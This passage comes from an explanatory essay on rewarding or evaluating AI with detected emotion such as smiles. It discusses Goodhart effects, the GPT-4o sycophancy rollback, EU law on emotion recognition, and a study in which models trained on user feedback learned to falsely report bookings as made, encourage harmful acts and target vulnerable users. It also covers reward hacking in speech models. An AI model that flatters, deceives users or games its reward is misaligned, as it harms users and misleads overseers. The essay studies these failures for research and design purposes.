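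Hibbard's best reply came three days later, in the same exchange. He argued that people widely agree about what counts as a human being, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine will learn to classify things as people do if it is rewarded for agreeing with them. He had already revised his proposal along these lines. In the 2004 version, one learning process keeps updating the machine's definition of happiness, reinforced by people's agreement, and a second learns how to behave, reinforced by happiness as the first process defines it. Yudkowsky thought this only moved the problem to what counts as agreement, since the machine might count tiny loudspeakers chirping "Yes! Good job!"

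Yudkowsky is right to distinguish knowing a difference from being rewarded for it, and the distinction applies to far less powerful systems than the one he imagined. A language model that teaches fractions can probably explain that students sometimes smile out of politeness, but its reward comes from a detector that lacks this knowledge, and what the model knows doesn't affect the score. A more capable model with the same detector would just be better at finding things that raise the score. Hibbard is right that a capable system could learn what people mean by happiness, but the designer would have to build that knowledge into the reward, which would then no longer be a smile score.

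Hibbard moved some way from his original design. In 2006 he no longer wanted recognition of emotion to be hard-wired, and said he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from the 2001 paper. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) recalled that his later versions had asked the machine to value people's "long-term life satisfaction". The same year he published a paper on machines that delude themselves to collect reward. *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, a list of his writings, summarises that paper's solution, which is to define the goal in terms of the machine's model of the world. A tutor designed this way would try to make the student happy rather than produce a detected smile. It would therefore gain nothing by feeding the detector a stock photograph, though it could still flatter a real student.

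### Later critics of the objection

Loosemore, in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, calls the imagined machine the "Smiley Tiling Berserker" and argues that nobody would build it, because real developers put sanity checks in their systems. Checking code could compare each plan with what the programmers now say they intended, and they would object to a galaxy of smiley faces. Yudkowsky had considered such code and thought it an extremely good idea, but he feared that the machine might satisfy it by rewiring the programmers' brains. Loosemore asks why the machine wouldn't have to check with them before the rewiring. In his view, Yudkowsky tacitly assumes that efficiency overrides every other goal, when a designer could just as easily rank efficiency near the bottom.

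Loosemore also thinks the scenario depends on an outdated kind of AI, which reasons from explicit statements and treats its conclusions as certain. In his view, an intelligent system would know that its concepts are imprecise and that its reasoning can fail. He prefers designs in which a great many weak constraints jointly determine behaviour, as he believes they do in people, so that no single faulty definition could control the system.

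These arguments work better as design advice than as a defence of smile rewards. The checking code helps by putting the programmers' intentions ahead of the smiles, and spreading control over many constraints helps by making smiles only one of them. If the smile score is still the whole reward, the machine has no incentive to act on doubts about that score. Loosemore also quotes Yudkowsky's 2011 point that excluding every picture and doll wouldn't be enough, because the reward would still favour producing as many real smiling faces as possible.

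Other critics question the fourth step. Training strengthens whatever behaviour came before the reward, which doesn't guarantee that the system will end up wanting the reward itself. A machine trained on smiles might learn habits, such as telling a joke when someone is nearby, without ever trying to fill the galaxy with anything. This is a serious objection to treating the smiley galaxy as a prediction, though some people who use the example say they only mean that nobody knows how to rule out something equally bad. The objection is less reassuring for the tutor's designer, because a habit of telling jokes instead of explaining fractions is the kind of failure to expect from a small system.

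### Goodhart's law in two examples

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The smile score may correlate with good explanations as long as nobody is trying to raise it. If people do try, how quickly the correlation fails depends on what else raises the score, and in some cases it doesn't fail at all.

Suppose the tutor writes 16 explanations and the designer keeps the one that gets the highest smile score. Assume that smile scores and quality both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.58, the figure that Jaques and colleagues found between viewers' contentment and the rated quality of sketches. The highest of 16 random values from a bell curve is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The expected gain in quality is then:

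0.58 × 1.77 = 1.02 standard deviations

Choosing by smiles therefore achieves 58% of the improvement that choosing by quality itself would. A gain this large is the best argument for using an imperfect proxy. The correlation between smiles and quality is uncertain, and across its 95% confidence interval the gain in quality would range from about 0.5 to 1.4 standard deviations. The smile score also overstates the chosen explanation's quality, since the score is 1.77 standard deviations above average and the quality only 1.02.

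If the bell curves hold, choosing from more explanations keeps raising quality, though more and more slowly. But the curves may not hold at the extremes. Suppose one explanation in a thousand is a joke that has nothing to do with fractions, with a smile score 5 standard deviations above average and quality 1 standard deviation below.

| Explanations to choose from | Quality gain without jokes | Chance that a joke wins | Quality gain with jokes |
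|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.02 | 2% | 0.99 |
| 100 | 1.45 | 10% | 1.22 |
| 1,000 | 1.88 | 63% | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 2.23 | Over 99% | −1.00 |

The jokes have little effect with 16 explanations but cancel almost the whole benefit with a thousand, although the overall correlation between smiles and quality has barely changed. A designer who tested the proxy on a few hundred explanations might not have seen any jokes.

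In the second example, a tutor can choose how to divide ten units of effort between charm and quality. Each unit spent on charm raises smiles by 2 and lowers quality by 0.5, perhaps because compliments take up time the student needed for fractions. Each unit spent on quality raises both smiles and quality by 1.

| How the tutor divides its effort | Smiles | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| All on quality | 10 | 10 |
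| Half on each | 15 | 2.5 |
| All on charm | 20 | −5 |

In this example, every unit of effort moved from quality to charm adds 1 to smiles, so a tutor trained only on smiles ends up putting all its effort into charm. It teaches worse than a tutor that makes no effort at all. Charm makes students smile more than better explanations do, so the training goes wrong even though better explanations also make them smile and the fifth premise looks safe.

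The designer could easily miss this before training. Suppose the existing tutors all divide their effort equally but differ in their total effort. Each additional unit of effort then brings 1.5 more smiles and 0.25 more quality, so smiles correlate perfectly with quality and the tutors that get the most smiles are the best teachers. Training on smiles still makes the tutor worse, because it changes how the tutor divides its effort, which was the same for every tutor in the comparison.

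Jaques and colleagues' drawing program may have shown an early form of this effect when it learned to draw cats with bigger smiles. The reactions it learned from included one viewer's broad smile at a scribble.

### Pleasing people and benefiting them

A patient shows an AI system a picture of a mole. The correct answer is that it looks like melanoma and a doctor should see it this week. If the system gives that answer, the patient looks frightened. If it says the mole is harmless, the patient looks relieved. Optimising for a happy face would therefore favour the wrong answer. Better emotion detection wouldn't fix this, because the detector has already identified both emotions correctly.

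Bad news can be so rare that delivering it barely lowers the average happiness score. Suppose 95 of every 100 moles are harmless and the other 5 are cancerous, and that patients look happy exactly when they hear good news. A system that is always right produces 95 happy faces, while one that tells everybody not to worry produces 100. The second system scores higher even though it misses every cancer, and the small difference is enough for training to favour it.

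Comparing replies to the same patient, as LUSTER did with simulated users, rewards tact only when every candidate reply is true. If one is a false reassurance, that reply gets the highest score. Somebody has to remove the false replies first, using a standard that doesn't depend on the patient's face.

Tutors face a milder form of this problem whenever they tell a student that an answer is wrong. The student's pleasure still matters, and a miserable student may give up on fractions. But pleasure shows on the student's face immediately, while the benefit of being corrected may not appear until the exam.

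### What other approval signals did to language models

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

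The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. Its pre-release tests mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and trusted the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions. In an earlier statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

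Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, considers it risky to include thumbs-up data at all. OpenAI doesn't go that far in its account, and it can't show how much the clicks contributed to the sycophancy because it had changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and fresh data. It also called its explanation an early assessment.

The same argument applies fairly well to faces. A smile, like a click, reflects how an answer strikes the user at the time, and agreeable answers probably earn more of both. People at least have a moment to consider whether the answer was any good before they click. A company could also collect smiles from nearly every user with a camera, while only a few people click, so it could train on smiles much more heavily. Smiles are a noisier signal than clicks, which would slow the training down but wouldn't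 change its direction if flattery made users smile more on average.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied the same problem under controlled conditions. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and put it through a repeated cycle. The model talked to simulated users, another language model decided how each user would rate the conversation, and the team trained the first model on the especially good and bad ratings. Then the cycle began again with the updated model. The conversations were of four kinds:

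- In therapy-like chats, users wanted encouragement for something harmful, such as taking drugs. The model learned to encourage them.
- In booking chats, the booking tool failed, and users couldn't see the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip.
- In advice chats, users were unsure whether to try something harmful. The model learned to leave out the risks, because users who went ahead had a good time at first and gave better ratings afterwards.
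- In political chats, the model learned to agree strongly with users, however extreme their views.

These habits appeared within a few cycles. The team then made the therapy chats more realistic by letting most users respond well to honest advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and behaved properly with everyone else. This still happened when the vulnerable users were not described as gullible. Such a change would hardly affect an average over all users, and the team's standard sycophancy and toxicity tests often failed to detect it.

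The study's main weakness is that a language model supplied the feedback. Williams and colleagues admit that the advice chats were unrealistic and argue only that some real users would plausibly respond like the simulated ones. They found similar results with larger models, up to 27 billion parameters, and cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real people about whether answers were correct. A year later, RLVER found a milder version of the same drift, in which its models came to praise simulated users who mostly wanted other things.

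The booking result carries over to faces almost unchanged. A traveller who believes the flight is booked looks pleased, and the camera records the same expression whether or not the booking failed. A face shows how a person feels about the situation as they understand it, so a reward based on faces can reward a successful lie. The therapy result is less certain to carry over. Someone who wants permission to relapse may smile or look ashamed on getting it, and nobody has filmed enough of these conversations to know which is more common. If even a small group reliably smiled, the model could identify them from the text of the conversation alone.

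Warmth itself may also be a problem. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) describes models trained on replies rewritten to sound caring and close. The rewrites had to add empathy, reassurance and the tone of a trusted friend without changing any facts. Although nobody had rewarded the models for agreeing with users, they became less reliable and more sycophantic, and affirmed more of users' false beliefs.

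This finding is about the style of a model's replies, not about rewards from users, so it supports only part of the argument against smile rewards. If students smile more at a warm tutor, training on smiles will make the tutor warmer, and it may then become less likely to tell a student that one half plus one third isn't two fifths. Neither step is certain. Human teachers can be both warm and accurate, and a developer who checks the tutor's accuracy during training might keep both.

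### Remedies

The most obvious remedy is to combine smiles with a reward for the task, as Arakawa and colleagues did in their maze. In the charm example, suppose a fractions test measures quality and the designer gives it a weight of w:

reward = smiles + w × quality

A unit of charm is now worth 2 − 0.5w, and a unit of quality is worth 1 + w, so the tutor favours quality only if the weight w is above two thirds. Just below that, it still puts everything into charm, so the designer can't assume that setting the weight slightly too low does little harm. If the test picks up only half of each change in quality, the weight has to be above four thirds. This balance can go wrong in practice. In the GPT-4o update, OpenAI added rewards that weakened its main one, which had been discouraging sycophancy.

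A safer way to combine test scores and smiles is to rank explanations by test scores first and use smiles only to break ties. A more charming explanation could then never be chosen over one that the test showed to teach better. The designer would still need a good test of fractions.

Williams and colleagues also tried mixing examples of safe behaviour into the training, up to 75% of the data. This improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harm in therapy chats. Having another language model remove conversations that looked harmful before training often helped. In the booking chats, though, the model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead learned to steer users away from booking at all, which was harder for the filter to catch.

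Another approach is to limit how far training can move the tutor from where it started. Whether that helps depends on what the first steps of training do. In the joke example, choosing among 100 explanations is better than choosing among 16 or 1,000, so a well-placed limit would keep most of the benefit and avoid most of the damage. The designer can only find the right limit by measuring quality separately. In the charm example, the damage begins immediately. If the tutor starts with its effort divided equally and can move only two of its ten units of effort, smiles rise from 15 to 17 and quality falls from 2.5 to −0.5. The limit prevents the worst result, but leaving the tutor untrained would have been better.

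Delayed judgements more directly address the gap between pleasing people and benefiting them. The patient who was frightened on Monday may be very grateful in six months, unlike the one who received false comfort. The tutor's designer could ask students a week later whether an explanation had helped and give them a new problem to solve. Delay makes data scarcer, and it makes it harder to tell which explanation helped, because a student will have had many others by then. Delay also doesn't rule out manipulation. In Williams and colleagues' advice chats, the better ratings came after the user had acted on the bad advice, and the pleasant early effects of a harmful choice can outlast a week.

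The designer could also ignore smiles and only penalise signs of distress. Some evidence suggests that negative reactions are more informative. OpenAI reports that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and Cui and colleagues found lowered brows more informative than smiles. This penalty removes most of the incentive for charm, because a calm student already gives the best possible score. But it still penalises the correct diagnosis of melanoma and any problem that makes students frown in concentration.

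Penalising the tutor for every minute a student is frustrated would also give it an incentive to drive away the students who struggle most, because a student who has closed the laptop adds no penalty. Rewarding smiles doesn't create this incentive. Hibbard addressed the extreme version of this problem in 2006 by proposing that a machine should count people who have died as maximally unhappy, so that it could never gain by killing the unhappy ones. The tutor's designer would need a similar rule that assigns the worst possible score for any student who quits before learning the material.

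## Detected emotion as a measure for evaluating AI

A developer can leave detected emotion out of training and still use it to judge the finished tutor, by comparing the average smile scores of two versions. This requires only the first five premises, which are easier to meet here than in training.

Averaging over many students reduces the effect of random misreadings. If smile scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, the average of 200 students has a standard error of only about 0.02. The developer can also film each student with both tutors and compare the scores, which removes the effect of anything constant for that student, such as a naturally stern face or a bad camera. Half the students should start with each tutor, because expressions can drift over a session.

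Evaluators also have time to check the detector against self-report. Because they don't have to supply a reward after every explanation, as in training, they can stop a few hundred students and ask how they felt.

### When evaluation becomes selection

These advantages last only while the score doesn't influence which tutor the developer builds. Suppose the developer builds 50 versions, tests each on 10,000 students and releases the one with the highest average. If all 50 are equally good, their averages will still differ by chance, with a standard error of 0.003. The highest average will typically be about 0.007, or 2.25 standard errors, above the true value. The developer could detect this error by testing the winner on new students, where its lead would disappear.

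Testing with new students wouldn't help if a few of the versions flattered people. A flattering version would probably win the first test, and it would win again with every new sample because new students like compliments too. This is Goodhart's law again, but here the developer's choices favor flattery, as training would. Developers make such choices whenever they compare prompts or choose between saved copies of a model. *The False Resonance* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) raises the same concern about a popular score for emotional speech. Teams use the score to choose between models long before they pay for listening tests, so a flaw in it can influence development even if nobody uses it as a reward.

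One safeguard is to keep a second measure out of the selection. The developer could choose a version by its smile score and then give that version's students a fractions test. But if the developer responds to a poor result by trying the runner-up, and then the version after that, the fractions test has become a selection measure too.

### The tests a measure must pass

Psychologists have the same difficulty with questionnaires, since nobody can observe loneliness or enjoyment directly. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (2023) and *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025) propose applying psychologists' methods to AI. If the smile score is supposed to measure how much students enjoy an explanation, it should pass these tests:

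- Convergent validity: it agrees with other measures of the same thing. Students with high smile scores should also tend to say that they enjoyed the explanation. The other measure needs to be a sound one, because two detectors trained on AffectNet could agree by making the same mistakes.
- Discriminant validity: it is independent of things it should not measure, such as the lighting, or whether the student is talking.
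- Stability: it gives similar results when the developer repeats the measurement under similar conditions. Psychometricians call this reliability, but that word has so far meant how often people in an emotion make the expected face.
- Measurement invariance: a given score means the same thing in every group of users.

A measure can pass one of these tests and fail the others. For example, a broken detector that always returned 0.5 would be perfectly stable. The developer may also want predictive validity, the ability to forecast a later outcome that matters, such as a student's exam result.

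Invariance is easiest to explain with a formula:

smile score = a + b × enjoyment

The intercept, a, is the score of a student with zero enjoyment, and the loading, b, is how much the score rises when enjoyment rises by one unit. Averages can be compared between groups only if both numbers are the same in each group. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026), which develops a questionnaire, tests for equal loadings first and then for equal loadings and intercepts together. A detector needs the same checks, because unequal loadings and unequal intercepts call for different remedies.

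### Two equally good assistants

Suppose people enjoy two assistants equally, and a perfect detector would give each an average smile score of 0.50. The real detector scores one group of users 0.1 too low, which is plausible given the differences by age and race described earlier. That group makes up 60% of assistant A's sample and 40% of assistant B's.

- A's average is 0.50 − 0.60 × 0.1 = 0.44.
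- B's average is 0.50 − 0.40 × 0.1 = 0.46.

Assistant B appears better by 0.02. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 and there are n people per assistant, the standard error of the difference is 0.3 × √(2/n).

| People per assistant | Standard error | False difference of 0.02, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.042 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.0042 | 4.7 |
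| 100,000 | 0.0013 | 14.9 |

A difference of about two standard errors is conventionally considered significant. A small company with 1,000 users per assistant would correctly report no clear difference. A large one with 10,000 would find a gap that chance produces only two or three times in a million, and would probably announce that B is better. Its statistics would be correct, but the gap is due to the detector, so collecting more data only makes the wrong conclusion look more certain.

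This error is a difference in intercepts. The company can remove it by assigning users to assistants at random, so that each assistant gets about the same share of the group that the detector misreads. It could also compare the assistants within each group, where both would score 0.40 in one group and 0.50 in the other.

Random assignment doesn't correct a difference in loadings. Suppose the company has two equally large groups of users and randomly assigns half of each group to assistant A and half to assistant B. A raises the first group's true smile score by 0.10 and leaves the second group's unchanged, while B does the reverse, so each produces an average gain of 0.05. If the detector registers only half of any change in the first group's smiles, A's measured gain is 0.025 and B's is 0.05, so B looks twice as good. Comparing each person with themselves doesn't help, because the detector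 still halves any change in the first group. To find the problem, the company would have to check the detector against another measure, such as self-report, within each group.

An assistant can also affect how accurate the detector is. Students move their mouths when they answer a voice tutor aloud. If the software counts some of that movement as smiling, a voice tutor will score higher than a text tutor that students enjoy equally, even if the same students use both in a randomised trial. The developer could test for this by filming students as they read a dull paragraph aloud and checking whether the software detects smiling.

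### Emotional use of ChatGPT

Some of the largest published studies of AI users' emotions have analyzed text instead of faces. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes 25 classifiers written by researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. Each classifier prompts a language model with a question about a conversation, such as whether the user seems lonely or the assistant uses a pet name. The researchers ran the classifiers on over 3 million ChatGPT conversations without any person reading them. The conversations were spoken, but the classifiers used transcripts, so the user's tone of voice didn't affect the results.

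Phang and colleagues also surveyed users and received 4,076 responses. About 400 respondents had enough English conversations to compare with their answers. Those who said they considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers in a larger share of their conversations. This is some evidence of convergent validity, though the group was small and self-selected. The evidence also concerns people's attachment to ChatGPT rather than how they felt during a conversation. The researchers treat the classifiers as a way to describe patterns across many users, and expect them to get some individual conversations wrong.

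Detected emotion could badly mislead a developer comparing two versions of a product if different kinds of people choose each version. In a preliminary sample of 398,707 ChatGPT conversations, most classifiers detected emotional cues three to ten times as often in voice as in text. Phang and colleagues then ran a trial that assigned people to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and found no clear evidence that voice users showed more emotional cues. They infer that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice. The classifiers may have worked properly in both cases, but the higher rates on the open platform would then reflect who chose voice rather than an effect of voice itself.

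The trial also analyzed the assistant's messages separately from the users'. The engaging voice triggered the classifiers for the assistant's messages more than the neutral voice did, but the users' messages didn't show the same pattern. A score that combined both sides of the conversation would have counted the assistant's warmth as a reaction from the user.

The researchers relied on self-report to learn whether people were better off. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial in more detail. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Crossing the three versions with three kinds of task (personal, non-personal and open-ended) made nine conditions. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

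Among people who used the chatbot for the same length of time, those who used either voice were slightly less lonely than those who used text. The coefficients were −0.04 for the neutral voice and −0.03 for the engaging one, on a scale from 1 to 4. Voice users also reported less emotional dependence. These advantages shrank or disappeared with heavy use.

Even these results are hard to interpret, because the version affected how long people talked. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day and users of the engaging voice averaged 6.16. Comparing people who talked for six minutes a day therefore means comparing unusually keen text users with ordinary voice users. Heavier users also tended to be lonelier, so comparing people with equal usage could make voice look better than it was.

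The trial had no group without a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues can't say whether the small overall fall in loneliness came from ChatGPT or from something else, such as the holidays. They also didn't assign people to heavy or light use, so they can't tell whether heavy use makes people lonelier or lonely people use the chatbot more. Only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited finished, so the results describe those willing to keep going for a month.

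Participants rated the valence and arousal of their mood after each day's session. Researchers could use data like this to validate a detector of momentary feelings by having it score each day's conversation and comparing the score with the participant's rating.

In one analysis of roughly 6,000 heavy voice users, most rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers, while a few triggered them in more than half their conversations. Averages would have hidden this difference, which is one of the study's main findings. If a new version of an assistant harmed only users like those few, its average score would hardly change.

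### Sentiment in conversations with Claude

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) measures how the tone of users' messages changed while they talked to Claude, the company's assistant. Anthropic started with about 4.5 million conversations and kept 131,484 in which people sought things like advice, counselling or companionship. To analyse tone, it left out roleplay and used only conversations with at least six user messages. A small Claude model rated the user's first three messages and last three messages on a five-point scale from very negative (−1) to very positive (+1), and Anthropic subtracted the first rating from the second.

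On average, users' language became slightly more positive. Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) adds that the most common result was no change and large swings in either direction were rare. Without this check, an average change near zero could hide a group of users who became much more distressed.

The appendix also reports that, on public test sets, the rating model agreed with the labels for 92.4% of film reviews, 84.1% of examples from a second set with two categories, and 67.6% of tweets, which had three. These are reasonable results, but film reviews and tweets are different from a conversation about a divorce. Anthropic found that many disagreements arose because its model rates the tone of the language rather than the writer's opinion of the subject.

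The instructions to the model apply this distinction strictly, directing it to ignore the topic completely and giving "I feel such peace thinking about death" as an example of positive sentiment. This measures tone consistently, but a developer who used the same score to compare two assistants could count a suicidal user's sudden calm as an improvement.

Detected emotion can also improve during a conversation even if the AI did nothing to make the person feel better. Suppose a student begins with "I hate fractions and I'm going to fail" and later types "ok, what's three quarters plus an eighth?" The rating could rise from −0.5 to 0. The student may feel better, or may have just finished complaining and started working. Anthropic acknowledges this possibility in a footnote. People also tend to seek support when they feel worst, so some would have cheered up without any help.

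Anthropic says it measured language in single conversations, not emotional states, and it doesn't claim that Claude improved anyone's lasting mood. It also hadn't studied whether users became dependent on Claude. One of its researchers told Axios (*How Claude became an emotional support bot*, 2025) that the absence of clear negative spirals was reassuring. It is somewhat reassuring, but if people's language drifts towards neutral anyway, that could hide a mild decline in how they feel.

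Comparing two assistants would be more reliable. If a company randomly assigned users to them, the usual drift towards neutral language would affect both and mostly cancel out. The drift wouldn't cancel out if only one assistant ended every conversation by asking whether it had helped, since many people would politely say yes.

### Generated faces and voices

Evaluators can also use emotion classifiers to score AI-generated faces and voices. The right target here is the onlooker's impression, as with Schuhmann and colleagues' animated characters.

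Human judgments also give a realistic idea of what counts as a good score. In *Speech Driven Talking Face Generation from a Single Image* (2020), people named the intended emotion in 59.2% of real videos, 55.3% of videos from the new system and 28.9% of videos from an older one. The new system's score was low in absolute terms but only 3.9 percentage points below the score for real videos. In *EAMM* (2022), 20 participants chose among eight emotions for silent generated videos and were right 58% of the time.

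Human tests are slow, so developers often use a classifier instead. *EmoHead* (2025), for example, reports how often emotion recognition software finds the requested emotion in its generated videos. The classifier also needs checking. In *Text-Driven Emotionally Continuous Talking Face Generation* (2026), three experts voted on whether a classifier's labels were correct and accepted 87.0% of them on one set of frames and 85.3% on another. These figures may overstate the classifier's accuracy, because people can accept a suggested label when they would have chosen a different one.

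Automatic scores for emotional speech have done badly in several tests. A common method uses a network called emotion2vec to turn each recording into a long list of numbers. Developers compare the list for a generated voice with the list for a reference recording, and treat a close match as a sign of similar emotion. Tsai and colleagues gave the method a reference and two other recordings, only one of which had the same emotion as the reference, so random guessing would be right half the time.

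In the hardest version, the recording with the wrong emotion repeated the reference's words, and the one with the right emotion used different words. The basic emotion2vec network picked the right recording in only 3.4% of trials on one dataset of actors and 20% on another. It was responding mostly to the words, a clear failure of discriminant validity. Later versions did better, but on the dataset where the team could test them, they scored 50% to 53%, about the same as guessing.

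Two systems under comparison usually read the same sentence, and Tsai and colleagues tested that case too. They used 400 pairs of generated recordings with identical words and the same cloned voice, for which at least four of five human raters agreed on the better match. The later versions of the network picked the same recording as the raters in 52% to 65% of cases.

In other studies too, automatic emotion scores matched human ratings poorly. In *Towards Emotionally Consistent Text-Based Speech Editing* (2025), listeners gave genuine recordings an average of 4.67 for how well the voice matched the emotion of the text, but an audio language model found the labelled emotion in only 52.1% of them. One edited version scored almost as high with the model, at 49.3%, although listeners heard the difference easily and rated it 4.13. *EmoVoice* (2025) tested emotion similarity and used GPT-4o and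 Gemini models as judges. For individual sentences, every measure's correlation with human ratings was below 0.5. Developers have since replaced those models.

A more promising approach is to train the judge on the comparison it will make. *Toward Human-Aligned Judgement of Speech Emotion Similarity* (2026) collects people's judgments of which of two recordings sounds emotionally closer to a reference, and how strongly they prefer it, then trains a model to predict these judgments. Comparisons also avoid a weakness of rating scales. *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (2026) notes that listeners' ratings depend on what else they hear and cluster near the top of the scale, which makes it hard to tell two good systems apart.

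### One classifier as teacher and examiner

Even a classifier that agrees well with onlookers can give misleading results if the developer also used it to train the system being evaluated. *Emotionally Enhanced Talking Face Generation* (Goyal, Uppal and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that makes a person in a video appear to speak with a chosen emotion. During training, an emotion classifier was applied to each generated frame, and the system was penalized when the classifier didn't detect the requested emotion. The team then scored the finished videos with a classifier of the same design, trained on the same dataset of 91 actors.

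Suppose both classifiers had learned to treat a bright patch around the mouth as a smile, because the happy actors showed their teeth. The generator could then get the first classifier to label a video happy by adding a bright patch, and the second would label it happy for the same reason. If viewers saw happiness in 60 of 100 videos and only a bright patch in another 35, the reported accuracy could be 95%. This example is invented, and nothing suggests that Goyal and colleagues' system did this, but their classifier's score couldn't have revealed it if it had.

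Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *RRPO*, trained a Mandarin speech model with a reward from an emotion recogniser. The model learned to produce unnatural mouth clicks and harsh consonants because they raised the reward. The team then built a more robust recogniser, partly by training it on mixed and slightly distorted speech, and used it for the reward instead. Twenty native speakers rated 50 sentences from each system on a scale from 1 to 5.

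| Speech model | Emotional expression | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 3.27 | 3.65 |
| Trained to imitate emotional recordings | 3.52 | 3.72 |
| Rewarded by the ordinary recogniser | 3.65 | 3.61 |
| Rewarded by the tougher recogniser | 3.78 | 3.81 |

The ordinary recogniser was of some use as a reward, since listeners heard more emotion in speech from the model trained with it. They also found that speech a little less natural than the imitation-trained model's. The team calls the drop substantial, but the two ratings overlap within their margins of error (0.13 and 0.07). The clicks are stronger evidence of the problem. An evaluation that used only the same recogniser would have counted them as better emotional expression.

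The same conflict could arise commercially. Hume sells expression scores for training voice models and also publishes VoiceEQ, a ranking of voice models that combines automatic measures with human ratings. Google's gemini-3.1-flash-live leads with 3.76, ahead of OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 with 3.74. If a company trained a model on Hume's scores and the model then rose in the ranking, a buyer would need to know whether the human ratings had risen too. Publishing the two parts separately would make that easy to check.

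## Consent and the law on reading emotions from faces

A developer must also be allowed to collect the smile score. In the European Union, the main rules are in the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has published guidelines on how it interprets the Act, but they aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on what the Act means.

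### What counts as emotion recognition

The Act defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system for "identifying or inferring emotions or intentions of natural persons" from their biometric data. Biometric data is personal data that software extracts from physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. In *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), the European Commission counts facial expressions, voice, posture, heartbeat, eye movements and typing rhythm among these characteristics. It also interprets "emotion" broadly, so a company can't avoid the rules by claiming to detect an "angry attitude" instead of anger. The Act's examples of emotions include satisfaction and amusement. Pain and fatigue don't count, because they are physical states.

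Software that infers a mood from what a person writes falls outside the definition because the words aren't biometric data, but software that infers it from the rhythm of their typing falls inside. LUSTER's labels for users' messages are therefore probably outside, while software that scores a caller's tone of voice for frustration is inside. The distinction depends on where the data comes from, not on how much it reveals, so the definition covers a student's frown but not a typed message like "I hate fractions and I'm going to fail", even though the message reveals more.

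Noticing that someone is smiling is not emotion recognition either. The Commission's example is a broadcaster that counts how often its news presenters smile at the camera. Concluding that a presenter is happy would be emotion recognition. The fractions tutor's smile score is hard to classify, because the software could measure raised lip corners without outputting the word "happy". But the designer rewards smiles because they are supposed to show that the student is pleased, and the Commission treats expressions as covered once someone uses them to infer emotions.

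The case for placing a reaction mapping outside the definition is stronger, because it predicts a reward directly from facial movement. The case is weaker if the reward represents the user's approval, which is hard to distinguish from satisfaction. None of the Commission's examples of emotion recognition settles this.

### The rules and their dates

The Act's three main rules on emotion recognition apply to providers, who develop a system and put it on the market, and to deployers, the organisations that use it under their own authority.

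| Rule | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | No inferring of emotions in workplaces or educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons | 2 February 2025 |
| Notice | Deployers must tell people that the system is operating | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk listing | Risk management, data governance, human oversight and other safeguards | 2 December 2027 |

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. The law firm Cuatrecasas confirms in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the new start date covers stand-alone biometric systems.

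The European Commission interprets the exceptions to the ban narrowly. The medical exception covers only certified medical devices, and the safety exception covers protecting life and health, not preventing theft. An employer can't monitor staff for general stress or burnout. It may be able to detect dangerous lapses of concentration in people who handle hazardous chemicals, but it can't use the data for anything else. A developer therefore couldn't record workers' faces for safety and later train an assistant on the recordings.

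### A tutor in a school

A school that used the fractions tutor with its webcam detector would almost certainly break the ban. The Commission lists inferring students' interest and attention as prohibited, and says that measuring their satisfaction with learning is not a medical use. The ban covers public and private institutions, students of any age and online teaching, so it would still apply if the student took the lesson at home. *MathBuddy*, which estimates emotion from text and face, could still use text in a European school but would have to turn off the camera.

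The Commission allows a language-learning app with emotion recognition outside an educational institution, but not if an institution requires its students to use it. It is unclear whether the app is allowed when a teacher recommends it without requiring it. A student who wants to please the teacher may not feel free to refuse.

The Act exempts AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research, so a university team might be able to repeat Gordon and colleagues' robot experiment in a European preschool. A company testing a future product on a class probably couldn't rely on that exemption. A separate exemption covers development before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions.

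### An assistant at home

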